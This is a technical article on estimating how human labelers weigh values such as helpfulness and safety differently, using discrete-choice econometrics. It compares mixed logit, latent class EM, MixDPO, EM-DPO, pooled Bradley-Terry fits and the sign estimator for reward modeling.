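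In a logit model, someone with weights $b$ and someone with weights $-b$ together contribute an average of one pick to each option in any binary comparison. Binary choice shares therefore depend only on how many more people have weights $b$ than $-b$, for each $b$. If the weights are bounded and the attributes vary continuously around a tie, the shares completely determine this difference. The difference gives the whole distribution if nobody's weights are the exact reverse of anyone else's. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients* (2018) cites a similar condition from Ichimura and Thompson, who required all the weights to lie within some hemisphere. Their condition holds if everyone gives helpfulness a positive weight, which is a reasonable assumption about most labelers.

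Chidambaram and colleagues' proof is correct, but it relies on people who disagree about every attribute at once. In practice, binary data are weak because the evidence about spread comes entirely from the shape of the curve. The 71% in the example could also come from a population that ignores warmth but chooses with a scale of 0.74 instead of 1 when the answers differ in warmth.

### Two linked choices per person

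A developer can get more direct evidence by recording which choices came from the same person. The following derivation assumes that each person makes two binary choices and that the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other. Let a person's utility gaps in the two comparisons be $z_1$ and $z_2$, both small. The share of people who pick the first answer both times is approximately

$$E[\sigma(z_1)\,\sigma(z_2)] \approx \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 E[z_1] + \tfrac18 E[z_2] + \tfrac1{16} E[z_1 z_2].$$

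The single-choice shares give $E[z_1]$ and $E[z_2]$, so only $E[z_1 z_2]$ is unknown. If both comparisons vary only safety, this term gives the mean square of the safety weight, and so its variance. If one varies helpfulness and the other safety, it gives the covariance, which shows whether people who care more about helpfulness also tend to care more about safety. Two linked choices therefore determine all the second moments. If the weights are normally distributed, they also determine the whole distribution, since *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) notes that a normal distribution is determined by its means and covariances.

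The derivation extends to distributions of any shape. Every odd derivative of the logistic curve is nonzero at a two-way tie, so single choices identify all the odd moments of the weights. With two linked choices, taking one derivative in the first comparison and three in the second gives the fourth moments, one and five give the sixth, and so on. Two linked binary choices per person therefore identify the entire distribution, under the same conditions on attributes, independence, noise and moments as in Fox and colleagues' theorem.

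This is less surprising when two linked binary choices are treated as one choice from a larger menu. Sandomirskiy and colleagues combine the two decisions into a *product menu*, whose options are the four possible pairs of picks. For a person with fixed weights, the product of the two binary logits is exactly a logit over those four pairs. They also prove that, with a single attribute, the two choices are uncorrelated only if everyone has the same weight. This result does not require small utility gaps.

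In the warmth example, if each labeler makes two comparisons with the same two-point gap, indifferent labelers pick the same style both times in 50% of cases. The rate is 64% when labelers' weights are split between +0.6 and −0.6, and 85% when they are split between +1.2 and −1.2. Linked choices also require less data here. Separating the ±0.6 case from indifference by two standard errors takes about 50 people making two binary choices each, compared with about 460 people making one three-way choice each.

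### How far the impossibility result extends

Chidambaram and colleagues state in their abstract that binary comparisons are insufficient to identify preferences from "finite user data and infinite users", and in the text they extend the claim to any finite number of observations per user. However, their proof covers only one binary choice per person. Their counterexample fails when two choices can be linked to the same person, because a population split between $b$ and $-b$ can then be distinguished from an indifferent one.

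The broad claim holds if the choices are anonymous, since a second choice that the analyst can't link to the first is just another single choice. The authors introduce their identification question by assuming no access to annotator identities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no method that minimises an average loss over the data can consistently estimate how much reward differences vary across users. A survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, omits the anonymity condition and states that rankings of three or more answers are "necessary for identification", but binary choices linked to the same annotator are a counterexample.

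Part of the confusion may come from mixing up two goals. To recover one person's weights, an analyst needs that person to make enough comparisons to satisfy the rank condition, which Chidambaram and colleagues consider impractical for a reward model with thousands of features. The analyst also needs that person's choice probabilities, which a single answer to each question does not provide. To recover the distribution of weights across a population, the analyst can pool pairs of choices from many people, none of whom has to answer more than two questions.

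*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a logit or measured attributes. It compares how often two people disagree about a question with how often one person gives different answers when asked it twice. The gap between these rates measures persistent disagreement. In the warmth example with weights of ±0.6, two people disagree 50% of the time and one person changes their answer 36% of the time, so the gap is 14 points. The gap shows that people differ in their choice probabilities, but converting it into a variance of weights still requires a model of how attributes affect choices.

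They give a third explanation for an even split, that people have no preference and pick at random because the form forces them to choose. Repeated questions can't separate this from ordinary noise, but an option to abstain can, because it shows directly how many people decline to choose.

Using linked choices to measure differences in weights depends on the noise being independent between choices, but some habits carry over from one choice to the next. A labeler who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it, and one who dislikes a particular phrase will dislike it again. Both would look like stable differences in weights. Using different answers with the same attribute differences avoids much of this problem. Randomising the order separately for each choice prevents a habit of picking the answer on the left from creating a correlation. Linked data does not require many choices per person.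 Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between AI answers. It has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 each, although those users chose their own prompts.

### Experiments with two and three options

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their argument on simulated people. They used 990 short phrases about personality, each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five traits, and created three types of person with different weights on the traits. Types 1 and 2 each made up 30% of the population and had exactly opposite weights. Type 3 made up the other 40%. Each simulated person made one choice, from either two or three phrases. They trained several language models with EM-DPO, an algorithm that sorts people into types while it trains a model for each type. For each type, they used the score of the model that suited it best.

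| Training method | Accuracy, type 1 | Accuracy, type 2 | Accuracy, type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped with the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below what was possible when the types were known. The evidence is also thin. The paper lists 256 evaluation examples, and if each accuracy rests on that many, its standard error is about three percentage points, so the gain for type 2 could easily be chance. A choice from three phrases also contains more information than a choice from two, even when both identify the weights. Comparing one three-way choice with two linked binary choices per person would be a more useful test for a developer.

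A second experiment used linked binary choices from 1,500 simulated people in four countries, based on opinion polls. Each person was given 32 questions. EM-DPO's models were 71% to 77% accurate for the four countries, close to the accuracy of models trained with the countries known. However, a single model for everyone scored 68% to 75%, so the countries' answers may have been too similar for this to be a demanding test.

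The table below assumes logit noise of known size, weights that are independent of the menus and, except in the first row, suitable variation in the attributes.

| Data | What they identify | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One binary choice per person, all on the same comparison | The average choice probability | The average utility gap and the spread of weights |
| One binary choice per person, on varied comparisons | The mean weights | The variance, if some people's weights are the reverse of others' |
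| The same, when nobody's weights are the reverse of anyone else's | The whole distribution, if weights are bounded | Each person's own weights |
| One choice per person from three or more options | The whole distribution | Each person's own weights |
| Two linked binary choices per person | Means, variances and covariances, and through higher derivatives the whole distribution | Each person's own weights |
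| Many linked binary choices per person, repeated and of full rank | Each person's own weights | Whether large weights reflect strong values or low noise |
| One choice per person, with an option to abstain | The average preference and the share who decline to choose | How far the remaining disagreement is persistent |

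## Fitting models in which people weigh values differently

Even with linked choices from many labelers, an analyst has to decide what form the differences between people can take before fitting anything.

The simplest approach lets the weights depend on traits that the developer has recorded. If medical training adds 0.5 to a labeler's safety weight of 0.6, the utility contains the term (0.6 + 0.5 × medical) × safety. The model is still an ordinary logit with a concave log-likelihood, but it misses every difference between people with the same recorded traits. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, note that most choice data include few traits, which is partly why researchers began modeling unobserved differences. But Fiebig and colleagues also cite a study that asked people how much they valued each attribute, and using the answers doubled one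 measure of the model's fit.

A latent class model assumes that labelers fall into a few unobserved types, such as those who like warm answers and those who dislike them. The types are easy to describe, and the weights can be correlated in any way across types. But everyone within a type has identical weights, and Fiebig and colleagues cite evidence that these models understate how much people differ.

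A mixed logit with normally distributed weights allows both positive and negative weights. This suits warmth, but a safety weight with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4 would be negative for 2.3% of labelers. A lognormal distribution keeps the weight positive but has a longer right tail. With the same mean and standard deviation, one labeler in a thousand has a safety weight above 3.1, compared with 2.0 under the normal. Train (2008), in *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, warns that lognormals give some people implausibly large weights.

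McFadden and Train proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. The theorem doesn't specify which distribution of weights is needed, and Fiebig and colleagues point out that practitioners often wrongly take it to mean that normally distributed weights are enough.

*Hierarchical Bayes* estimates the population's distribution of weights and each person's weights together. It usually assumes the same normal or lognormal distributions as a mixed logit, so it is a way of fitting that model. It is most useful when a developer wants estimates for individuals.

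### The probability of one person's choices

A mixed logit for linked choices assumes that a person's weights stay the same from one choice to the next. If person $n$ makes $T$ choices, and $P_{nt}(\beta)$ is the logit probability of the option they picked in choice $t$, the probability of the whole sequence is

$$P_n = \int \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} P_{nt}(\beta)\Big] f(\beta)\,d\beta.$$

The analyst must multiply the probabilities of each labeler's choices together before averaging over weights. Suppose half the labelers have a weight of +1.2 on warmth and half have −1.2, and one labeler twice picks an answer that is two points warmer than the alternative. The probability of both choices is 0.92² for the first half and 0.08² for the second, which averages to 42%. Averaging first gives 50% for each choice and 25% for the pair, because it ignores the fact that the same labeler made both choices.

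With normal or lognormal weights the integral has no exact formula, so software approximates it by simulation:

1. For each labeler, draw a few hundred vectors $\eta$ of independent standard normal numbers. Keep the same draws throughout, so that the likelihood changes only when the parameters do.
2. Choose trial means $\mu$ and a triangular matrix $L$, which sets the spreads and correlations. Convert each draw into weights $\beta = \mu + L\eta$, and take exponentials if the weights are lognormal.
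3. For each draw, calculate the logit probability of every choice the labeler made, and multiply these together.
4. Average the products over the labeler's draws to estimate $P_n$.
5. Add up $\log P_n$ over all labelers.
6. Adjust $\mu$ and $L$ to raise the total, and repeat from step 2 until it stops rising.

This log-likelihood is no longer concave, so an optimiser can stop at a local peak. The restarts in Helveston's software are useful here too.

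### The EM algorithm for latent classes

In a latent class model, the integral becomes a sum over classes, each with a share $s_c$ and weights $\beta_c$. Maximising the likelihood directly gets harder as the number of classes grows. The *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm avoids this by treating each person's class as missing data. It first uses the current estimates to calculate the probability that person $n$ belongs to class $c$:

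$$h_{nc} = \frac{s_c\prod_t P_{nt}(\beta_c)}{\sum_k s_k \prod_t P_{nt}(\beta_k)}.$$

It then updates the estimates. Each class's new share is the average of $h_{nc}$ over people. Its new weights come from an ordinary logit fitted to everyone's choices, with each person's choices counted in proportion to $h_{nc}$. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

Suppose 100 labelers each make three choices between a warm answer and a plain one. The warm answers score two points higher on warmth and match the plain ones on everything else. The algorithm starts with two classes of equal size, with warmth weights of +0.6 and −0.6.

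| Warm picks out of three | Labelers | Probability of the class that likes warmth | Labelers counted in that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 0.973 | 38.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.769 | 15.4 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.231 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 25 | 0.027 | 0.7 |

The last column adds up to about 58, so the estimated share of labelers who like warmth rises from 50% to 58%. Weighted this way, 86% of their choices are warm, which implies a weight of 0.91 per point. The other class makes 19% warm choices and has a weight of −0.72. Further rounds bring the weights to 0.95 and −0.90 and the shares to 61% and 39%. These values reproduce the four counts exactly.

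The classes must start with different weights. If they start identical, every labeler gets the same class probabilities and the classes never separate. Train splits the sample into as many groups as there are classes and fits a logit to each group to get starting values. The algorithm can still stop at a local maximum, which Hess notes is common with latent classes. Two fits of the same model can therefore differ only because one stopped at a lower maximum, so analysts run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the best result.

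Adding a class never worsens the best possible fit, so the likelihood alone can't determine the number of classes. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) requires each extra parameter to raise the log-likelihood by at least half the logarithm of the sample size. In the warmth example with 100 labelers, a second class adds two parameters and raises the log-likelihood by 33.4, well above the required 4.6. A third class can't improve the fit because two classes already fit perfectly.

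The answer is seldom this clear with real data. Train observes that applied studies often use only two or three classes, partly because larger models are hard to fit. Using EM, he fitted a model with 20 classes and seven attributes (159 parameters) to nearly 10,000 choices in under half an hour. *Fitting nonparametric mixed logit models via expectation-maximization algorithm* (Pacifico, 2012) provides a routine for adding classes in this way. With 20 classes, the analyst is approximating a continuous distribution, and it would be a mistake to treat each class as a real type of person.

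### When some people are noisier than others

Labelers with the same exchange rate can differ in how noisy their choices are, as Agents 1 and 2 did earlier. These differences make all the estimated weights rise and fall together from person to person, just as they would if some people cared more about everything.

People in real populations probably differ both in their tastes and in how noisy their choices are. The table describes three populations in which each weight is a taste multiplied by the person's scale, and tastes and scale are independent and lognormal. The log of a weight is therefore the sum of the log taste and the log scale, and its variance is the sum of their variances.

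| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of log scale | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Variance of each log taste | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Correlation between the log tastes | 0.31 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Variance of each log weight | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Correlation between the log weights | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

In Population 1, people who care more about helpfulness also tend to care more about safety. In Population 3, they tend to care less about safety, but differences in noise hide this. If the median weights are the same, all three populations give the same choice probabilities in every menu, no matter how many linked choices each person makes.

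The *generalised multinomial logit* (G-MNL) was an attempt to separate the two sources. Fiebig and colleagues, whose article appeared in its final form in 2010, gave person $n$ the weights

$$\beta_n = \lambda_n b + \big[\gamma + \lambda_n(1-\gamma)\big]\eta_n,$$

where $b$ contains the average weights, $\eta_n$ is the person's normally distributed deviation from them, and $\lambda_n$ is a lognormal scale. The parameter $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how far the scale also multiplies the deviation. They fitted the model to ten datasets of hypothetical choices about subjects such as medical tests, mobile phones and pizza delivery. By BIC, a model with random scale beat a mixed logit with normal weights in all ten. G-MNL won in seven, and a simpler version in which people differ only in scale won in three. The random scale helped the model fit both people who decided almost entirely on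 one attribute and people who seemed to choose nearly at random.

In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012), Hess and Rose objected that such gains show only that the new distribution has a more suitable shape. They used 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between travel routes that differed in time and cost.

| Weights on time and cost | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
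|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlated | 5 | −9,654.0 |
| Normal, correlated, multiplied by a lognormal scale | 6 | −9,347.3 |
| Lognormal, independent | 4 | −9,462.8 |
| Lognormal, correlated | 5 | −9,326.7 |
| Lognormal, independent, multiplied by a lognormal scale | 5 | −9,326.5 |

Letting people differ in noise adds one parameter and raises the log-likelihood by 307 units from the first row to the second. This isn't strong evidence that they do differ in noise, because correlated lognormal weights fit even better without a separate scale. The last two rows describe the same distribution, since a product of lognormals is itself lognormal, and their fits differ only by simulation error. An analyst might still report large differences in noise after seeing only the last row, or correlated tastes after seeing only the row above it.

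Assuming that people differ only in how noisy their choices are can also distort the exchange rate. When Hess and Rose made that assumption, the estimated value of an hour's travel time fell from 37.91 kroner in an ordinary logit to 8.65 kroner.

Hess and Train (2017) concluded in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that a mixed logit with full correlation already allows for correlation from both differences in noise and other causes, although it doesn't separate them. With ten attributes, such a model has 45 correlations. The usual G-MNL has a single parameter for all of them, which picks up any correlation it can, whatever the cause. A significant estimate of that parameter is therefore not evidence of differences in noise.

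This argument is correct, but it doesn't change the earlier finding that normal weights fit those ten datasets poorly. Not every analysis needs full correlation, either. Hess and Train cite a comparison on ten datasets in which simpler patterns were often adequate, though no single pattern was best for every dataset. To separate noise from tastes, an analyst needs more information, such as a separate measure of how attentive each person was.

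An analyst who needs only exchange rates doesn't have to separate the two sources, because a person's scale cancels when one weight is divided by another. If the median weights are 0.4 and 0.8, the median exchange rate is 2 in all three populations in the earlier table, and 95% of people have a rate between 0.5 and 8.

### Why independence is not a neutral assumption

Analysts often save parameters by assuming that weights are independent of one another. This assumption applies to the helpfulness and safety weights in the ordinary form of the model, but to the helpfulness weight $\beta_h$ and the exchange rate $r$ in the form that uses helpfulness as the unit of utility.

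The safety weight in the second form is $\beta_h r$. If $\beta_h$ and $r$ are independent,

$$\text{Cov}(\beta_h, \beta_h r) = E[r]\,\text{Var}(\beta_h).$$

The helpfulness and safety weights are positively correlated whenever the average exchange rate is positive. For example, if the helpfulness weight has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the exchange rate has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.67. The analyst has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that labelers who care more about helpfulness also care more about safety.

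Assuming independent weights in the ordinary form has the opposite effect on exchange rates. The exchange rate is divided by the helpfulness weight, so the model gives people with a large helpfulness weight a low exchange rate. If the two weights are lognormal with equal spread on the log scale, the correlation between the log exchange rate and the log helpfulness weight is −0.71. Hess lists four papers in which the ordinary form fitted better and four in which the other form did, and attributes the differences to the distributions the analysts chose.

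The two forms give exactly the same model when the weights are lognormal with full correlation. The same is true of latent classes, provided that each class has its own full set of weights and no class gives helpfulness zero weight.

### Exchange rates without an average

Normally distributed weights can also leave the average exchange rate undefined. Suppose everyone has a safety weight of 0.8, and the helpfulness weight is normal with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A few people then have helpfulness weights very close to zero, which makes their exchange rates enormous. People with helpfulness weights between 0.001 and 0.01 add about 0.5 to the average exchange rate. Those between 0.0001 and 0.001 add another 0.5, and so does every further tenfold step towards zero. Negative weights near zero subtract equally large amounts, so the average is undefined.

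The earlier dispute about dividing one estimate by another concerned sampling error, which shrinks with more data. Here the problem is that, under the model itself, some people have almost no interest in helpfulness. The usual G-MNL has the same problem because it multiplies a normally distributed weight by a scale. In an example with yogurt brands, Helveston found that changing the price weight from fixed to normally distributed raised the variance of willingness to pay for one brand by two orders of magnitude.

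A lognormal weight in the denominator avoids the problem because it has very little probability near zero. With lognormal weights like those in the three populations, the exchange rate has a median of 2 and a mean of about 2.6. The long tail still raises the mean, so the median and a few percentiles describe the population better.

### MixDPO: random scale in training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) multiplies the reward gap between two answers by a fixed number, typically 0.1, before applying the logistic curve. In choice modelling terms, this number is a scale. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed scale with a random one from a lognormal or gamma distribution, and learns the distribution while training the language model. The method lets the strength of a preference vary but assumes that everyone agrees which answer is better, a limitation that Imai and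 colleagues acknowledge.

They trained two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on three datasets. PRISM has over 1,500 labelers and includes controversial topics, Community Alignment covers several cultures, and Anthropic's HH data concern helpfulness and harmlessness. For 425 test prompts, GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answer with the same model's answer before preference training. The table shows how often the trained model's answer won.

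| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

With Pythia, the gains on PRISM and the gamma version's gain on Community Alignment were statistically significant. The gamma version's large losses on the HH data were also significant. An appendix gives a second set of win rates, in which DPO scores 58.7% on PRISM with Pythia and the gamma version 64.0%, reducing the headline gain from 11.2 points to 5.3. The appendix also includes a lognormal distribution that stayed fixed during training. It scored 63.5%, while the learned one scored 61.0% at the same learning rate as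 in the table. Random scale may therefore help training for reasons unrelated to learning how labelers differ.

Imai and colleagues also interpret the learned variance as a measure of how much preference strength varies in each dataset. It was generally highest for Community Alignment and lowest for the HH data, as they expected. However, MixDPO draws a new scale for every comparison, even when the same labeler made several. Averaging over the draws just gives another S-shaped curve relating the reward gap to the choice probability. If each prompt has only one pair of answers, a flexible network can fit the same choices with a different curve by stretching or shrinking its reward gaps, so the choices don't determine the variance. Giving each labeler one scale for all their comparisons would use the information in repeated choices by the same person.

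### EM-DPO: latent classes in training

EM-DPO, which Chidambaram and colleagues tested in the experiments described earlier, does keep each labeler's choices together. It replaces the logit for each class with a separate language model, so labelers in different classes can disagree about which answer is better as well as how much better it is. It first multiplies the probabilities of a labeler's choices under each model and uses the results to calculate the probability that the labeler belongs to each class. It then trains every model by DPO on all the data, weighting each labeler's choices by the probability that the labeler belongs to that model's class.

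In the experiment with simulated people from four countries, the most informative baseline grouped people with a standard clustering method before training, then trained one model per group. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of EM-DPO's in every country, but EM-DPO produced larger *reward margins*, the average gap in score between the answers people picked and those they rejected.

| Average reward margin | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
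|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.61 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Clustering, then DPO | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| EM-DPO | 0.85 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.62 |
| Separate models, countries known | 0.73 | 1.30 | 1.23 | 1.18 |

Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO beat the models trained with known countries because it found further structure within each country. But multiplying all of a model's rewards by 1.3 would also raise its margins by 30% without changing any of its predictions. Because the accuracies were similar, the larger margins may reflect scale rather than a better account of anyone's values.

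EM-DPO also shares the practical problems of latent class models. Its results depend on starting values, which come from the clustering method, and the analyst has to choose the number of classes. The personality experiment simulated three types of people, yet the paper reports results for four estimated groups. Trying several starting points for several numbers of classes takes little computation with a logit, but with EM-DPO each attempt requires training a set of language models.

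### What a few choices reveal about one person

A developer who wants to tailor an AI to individual users needs each person's weights as well as the distribution of weights across the population. Hierarchical Bayes estimates both by alternating between two steps. It draws plausible weights for each person, given that person's choices and the current population distribution, then draws a new population mean and covariance, given everyone's weights. After many rounds, the draws describe the uncertainty about both. Hess and Train recommend this method for models with many parameters because it runs as fast with full correlation among the weights as without. They also note that it generally agrees with maximum likelihood in large samples.

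The estimate for one person combines their own choices with the population distribution. Suppose safety weights are normally distributed across labelers, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A new labeler compares ten pairs of answers that differ by one safety point and picks the safer answer nine times. Alone, these choices suggest a weight of 2.2. Combined with the population distribution, they give an estimate of about 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.35, only slightly below the 0.4 the developer started with. If the labeler picked the safer answer in 90 of 100 comparisons, the estimate would be about 1.7.

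This pull towards the average, called *shrinkage*, usually improves predictions, but it can mislead a developer about unusual people. Fiebig and colleagues cite a warning that a normal distribution pulls outliers in especially strongly because its tails are thin. A labeler with extreme views on safety would look fairly ordinary until they had made many choices. Train adds that the resulting distribution describes everyone who would make the same choices in the same comparisons, and after ten choices that group is still very mixed.

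Shrinkage also makes people look more alike than they are. If every labeler made ten such choices, the individual estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.2, half the true spread. A developer who wants to know how much labelers differ should therefore use the estimated population distribution, not a histogram of individual estimates.

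## What a single reward model recovers when labelers disagree

Most developers pool all labelers' choices and train one reward model on them, without modeling differences between labelers. If labelers weigh values differently, the resulting rewards are a compromise that generally doesn't equal the average of the labelers' utilities.

Suppose a new style of answer gives 70% of labelers 1 unit of utility more than the old style, and costs the other 30% 5 units. The average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the new style makes people worse off on average. If every labeler follows a logit, the share who pick the new style is

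$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-5) = 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.007 = 0.514.$$

A pooled Bradley-Terry model matches this share by scoring the new style about 0.055 higher than the old one. This difference has the wrong sign, and collecting more labels will not correct it.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a case of this form to show that the error has no upper limit. If the minority lost 50 units instead of 5, the average change would be −14.3, but the fitted advantage would fall only from 0.055 to 0.047. Someone who loses 5 units already rejects the new style 99.3% of the time, so a larger loss would barely change their choices.

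### How the fit averages people's weights

When comparisons vary several attributes, the pooled fit combines people's weights in a way that Aouad and colleagues describe exactly for one case. As with any logit, the fitted model has to reproduce the total of each attribute among the chosen answers. Let $X$ be the attribute differences in a random comparison, $\beta$ the weights of a random labeler and $\hat\beta$ the fitted weights. With unlimited data, the condition is

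$$E[\sigma(X\cdot\hat\beta)\,X] = E[\sigma(X\cdot\beta)\,X].$$

If $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a standard result called Stein's lemma states that $E[\sigma(X\cdot\beta)X] = \Sigma\beta\,E[\sigma'(X\cdot\beta)]$ for any fixed $\beta$. Applying it to both sides and cancelling $\Sigma$ gives

$$\hat\beta \propto E[w(\beta)\,\beta], \qquad w(\beta) = E_X[\sigma'(X\cdot\beta)].$$

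The fit is therefore a weighted average of labelers' value weights. The slope $\sigma'$ equals $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single choice, so $w(\beta)$, the weight a labeler gets in the average, is larger when their choices are less predictable. It is 0.25 for someone who picks at random and close to zero for someone who is nearly always certain, so the pooled fit counts labelers with more predictable choices less.

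For example, suppose half the labelers give helpfulness a weight of 1 and ignore safety, while the other half give safety a weight of 4 and ignore helpfulness. Suppose also that the differences in helpfulness and safety between the two responses in a pair are independent, each with a standard deviation of one point.

| | Helpfulness-minded half | Safety-minded half | True average | Pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
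| Helpfulness weight | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Safety weight | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Factor $w$ | 0.207 | 0.091 | | |

The average weights imply that a point of safety is worth four points of helpfulness, but the pooled fit puts it at 1.8.

Decided people have more influence on the fit than hesitant ones, but much less than in proportion to their weights. The factor $w$ shrinks in proportion to $1/|\beta|$, so the product $w\beta$ levels off instead of vanishing. In this example, its length is 0.21 for the helpfulness-minded labelers and 0.36 for the safety-minded ones, and it could never exceed 0.40 however strongly anyone felt. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that the most decided people have no influence on the fit in the limit.

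### The Borda count

In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell described the same compromise in terms of voting. They considered a reward model that can give each answer any score, rather than calculating the score from attributes. With enough data, the model ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Here, an answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against alternatives drawn at random from the dataset.

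*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* restates this result and illustrates two of its drawbacks. The first example has three equally common types of reader:

| | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who like length | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers who like brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Readers with a mild taste for the middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

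The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so a pooled reward model ranks it first.

The ranking can also depend on the mix of alternatives the developer included. Suppose two equally common types of labeler get utilities of 6 and 3 from answer P, 1 and 9 from answer Q, and 4 each from answer R. Q has the highest average utility. A pooled fit ranks Q first when R makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but ranks P first when R makes up 4%. The paper also estimated utilities from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and found that changing the mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking for 306 of them.

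*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that picks answers with the probabilities the pooled fit predicts, on the same kinds of comparison as in training. If utilities are linear in the features, everyone's expected utility is the same as if the model copied a randomly chosen labeler each time. In the new-style example, this model would use the new style 51.4% of the time. A language model trained to maximise the reward would use it more often, and without a penalty to limit this, it would always use it.

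### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a remedy that uses only which answer the majority prefers, not the size of the majority. They write a person's weights as $\bar\beta + \epsilon$, where $\bar\beta$ is the population mean, and assume that $\epsilon$ is symmetric, meaning that $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ have the same distribution. This holds for normally distributed weights but not for lognormal ones.

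If one answer leads by $t$ in average utility, the share of people who pick it is $E[\sigma(t + X\cdot\epsilon)]$. Under symmetry, this share is exactly one half when $t$ is zero, and it rises with $t$. The majority therefore always prefers the answer with the higher average utility. The *sign estimator* looks for the weights that agree with as many individual choices as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{|\theta|=1} \sum_i (2Y_i - 1)\,\text{sign}(X_i\cdot\theta),$$

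where $Y_i$ is 1 if the labeler picked the first answer and 0 otherwise. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number changes no signs, so the method recovers the ratios of the mean weights but not their size.

Two groups of equal size are always symmetric about their mean, so the sign estimator works in the example where half the labelers prioritize helpfulness and half prioritize safety. Suppose one answer is three points more helpful and one point less safe than another. Its average utility is 0.5 lower, and 48.5% of labelers pick it. The sign estimator correctly ranks it below the safer answer, while the pooled fit scores it 0.6 higher.

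The econometrician Charles Manski introduced this objective in 1975 as the *maximum score estimator*. He wanted to estimate binary choice models without assuming a shape for the noise, and required only that the noise have a median of zero in every comparison. Here, the noise is a labeler's deviation from the average, $X\cdot\epsilon$, plus the usual random term. Symmetry gives their sum a median of zero, so his argument applies even if the random term is symmetric but not logistic.

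The method needs more data than a logit because its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for a logit. The estimates are not normally distributed in large samples, so the usual standard errors don't apply. The attribute differences must also vary continuously around a tie, because coarse scores leave a range of weights that fit the choices equally well.

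The objective is a step function, which makes it hard to optimise, so Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training. The logistic loss would be more convenient, but it would produce the pooled fit again.

They tested the estimator on 200 simulated people, or "digital twins", each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer to the other in each of 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted weights on 2,880 features to each twin, used the average of these weights as the true target, and simulated choices.

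| | Pooled fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between estimated and true average weights | 63° | 42° |
| Pairs ranked differently from true average utility | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| The same, with differences between people scaled up 12 times | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The sign estimator also beat a latent class model with two, three or five classes, even though that model used data on which choices came from the same person. The test didn't impose symmetry, so the method can tolerate some departure from it. An angle of 42° is still large. It would lead to disagreement on 23% of pairs if answers differed equally in every direction, so much of the remaining error probably concerns features on which these answers seldom differ. The 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, in which the method predicted preferences more accurately than the pooled fit and several models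 of user groups.

Preferences in the new-style example are not symmetric, because 70% of people are 1.8 units above the average of −0.8 and 30% are 4.2 units below it. Since 51.4% of choices favor the new style, the sign estimator also ranks it first. The estimator therefore doesn't protect a minority with much more at stake than the majority, and neglect of such minorities is a common worry about pooled data.

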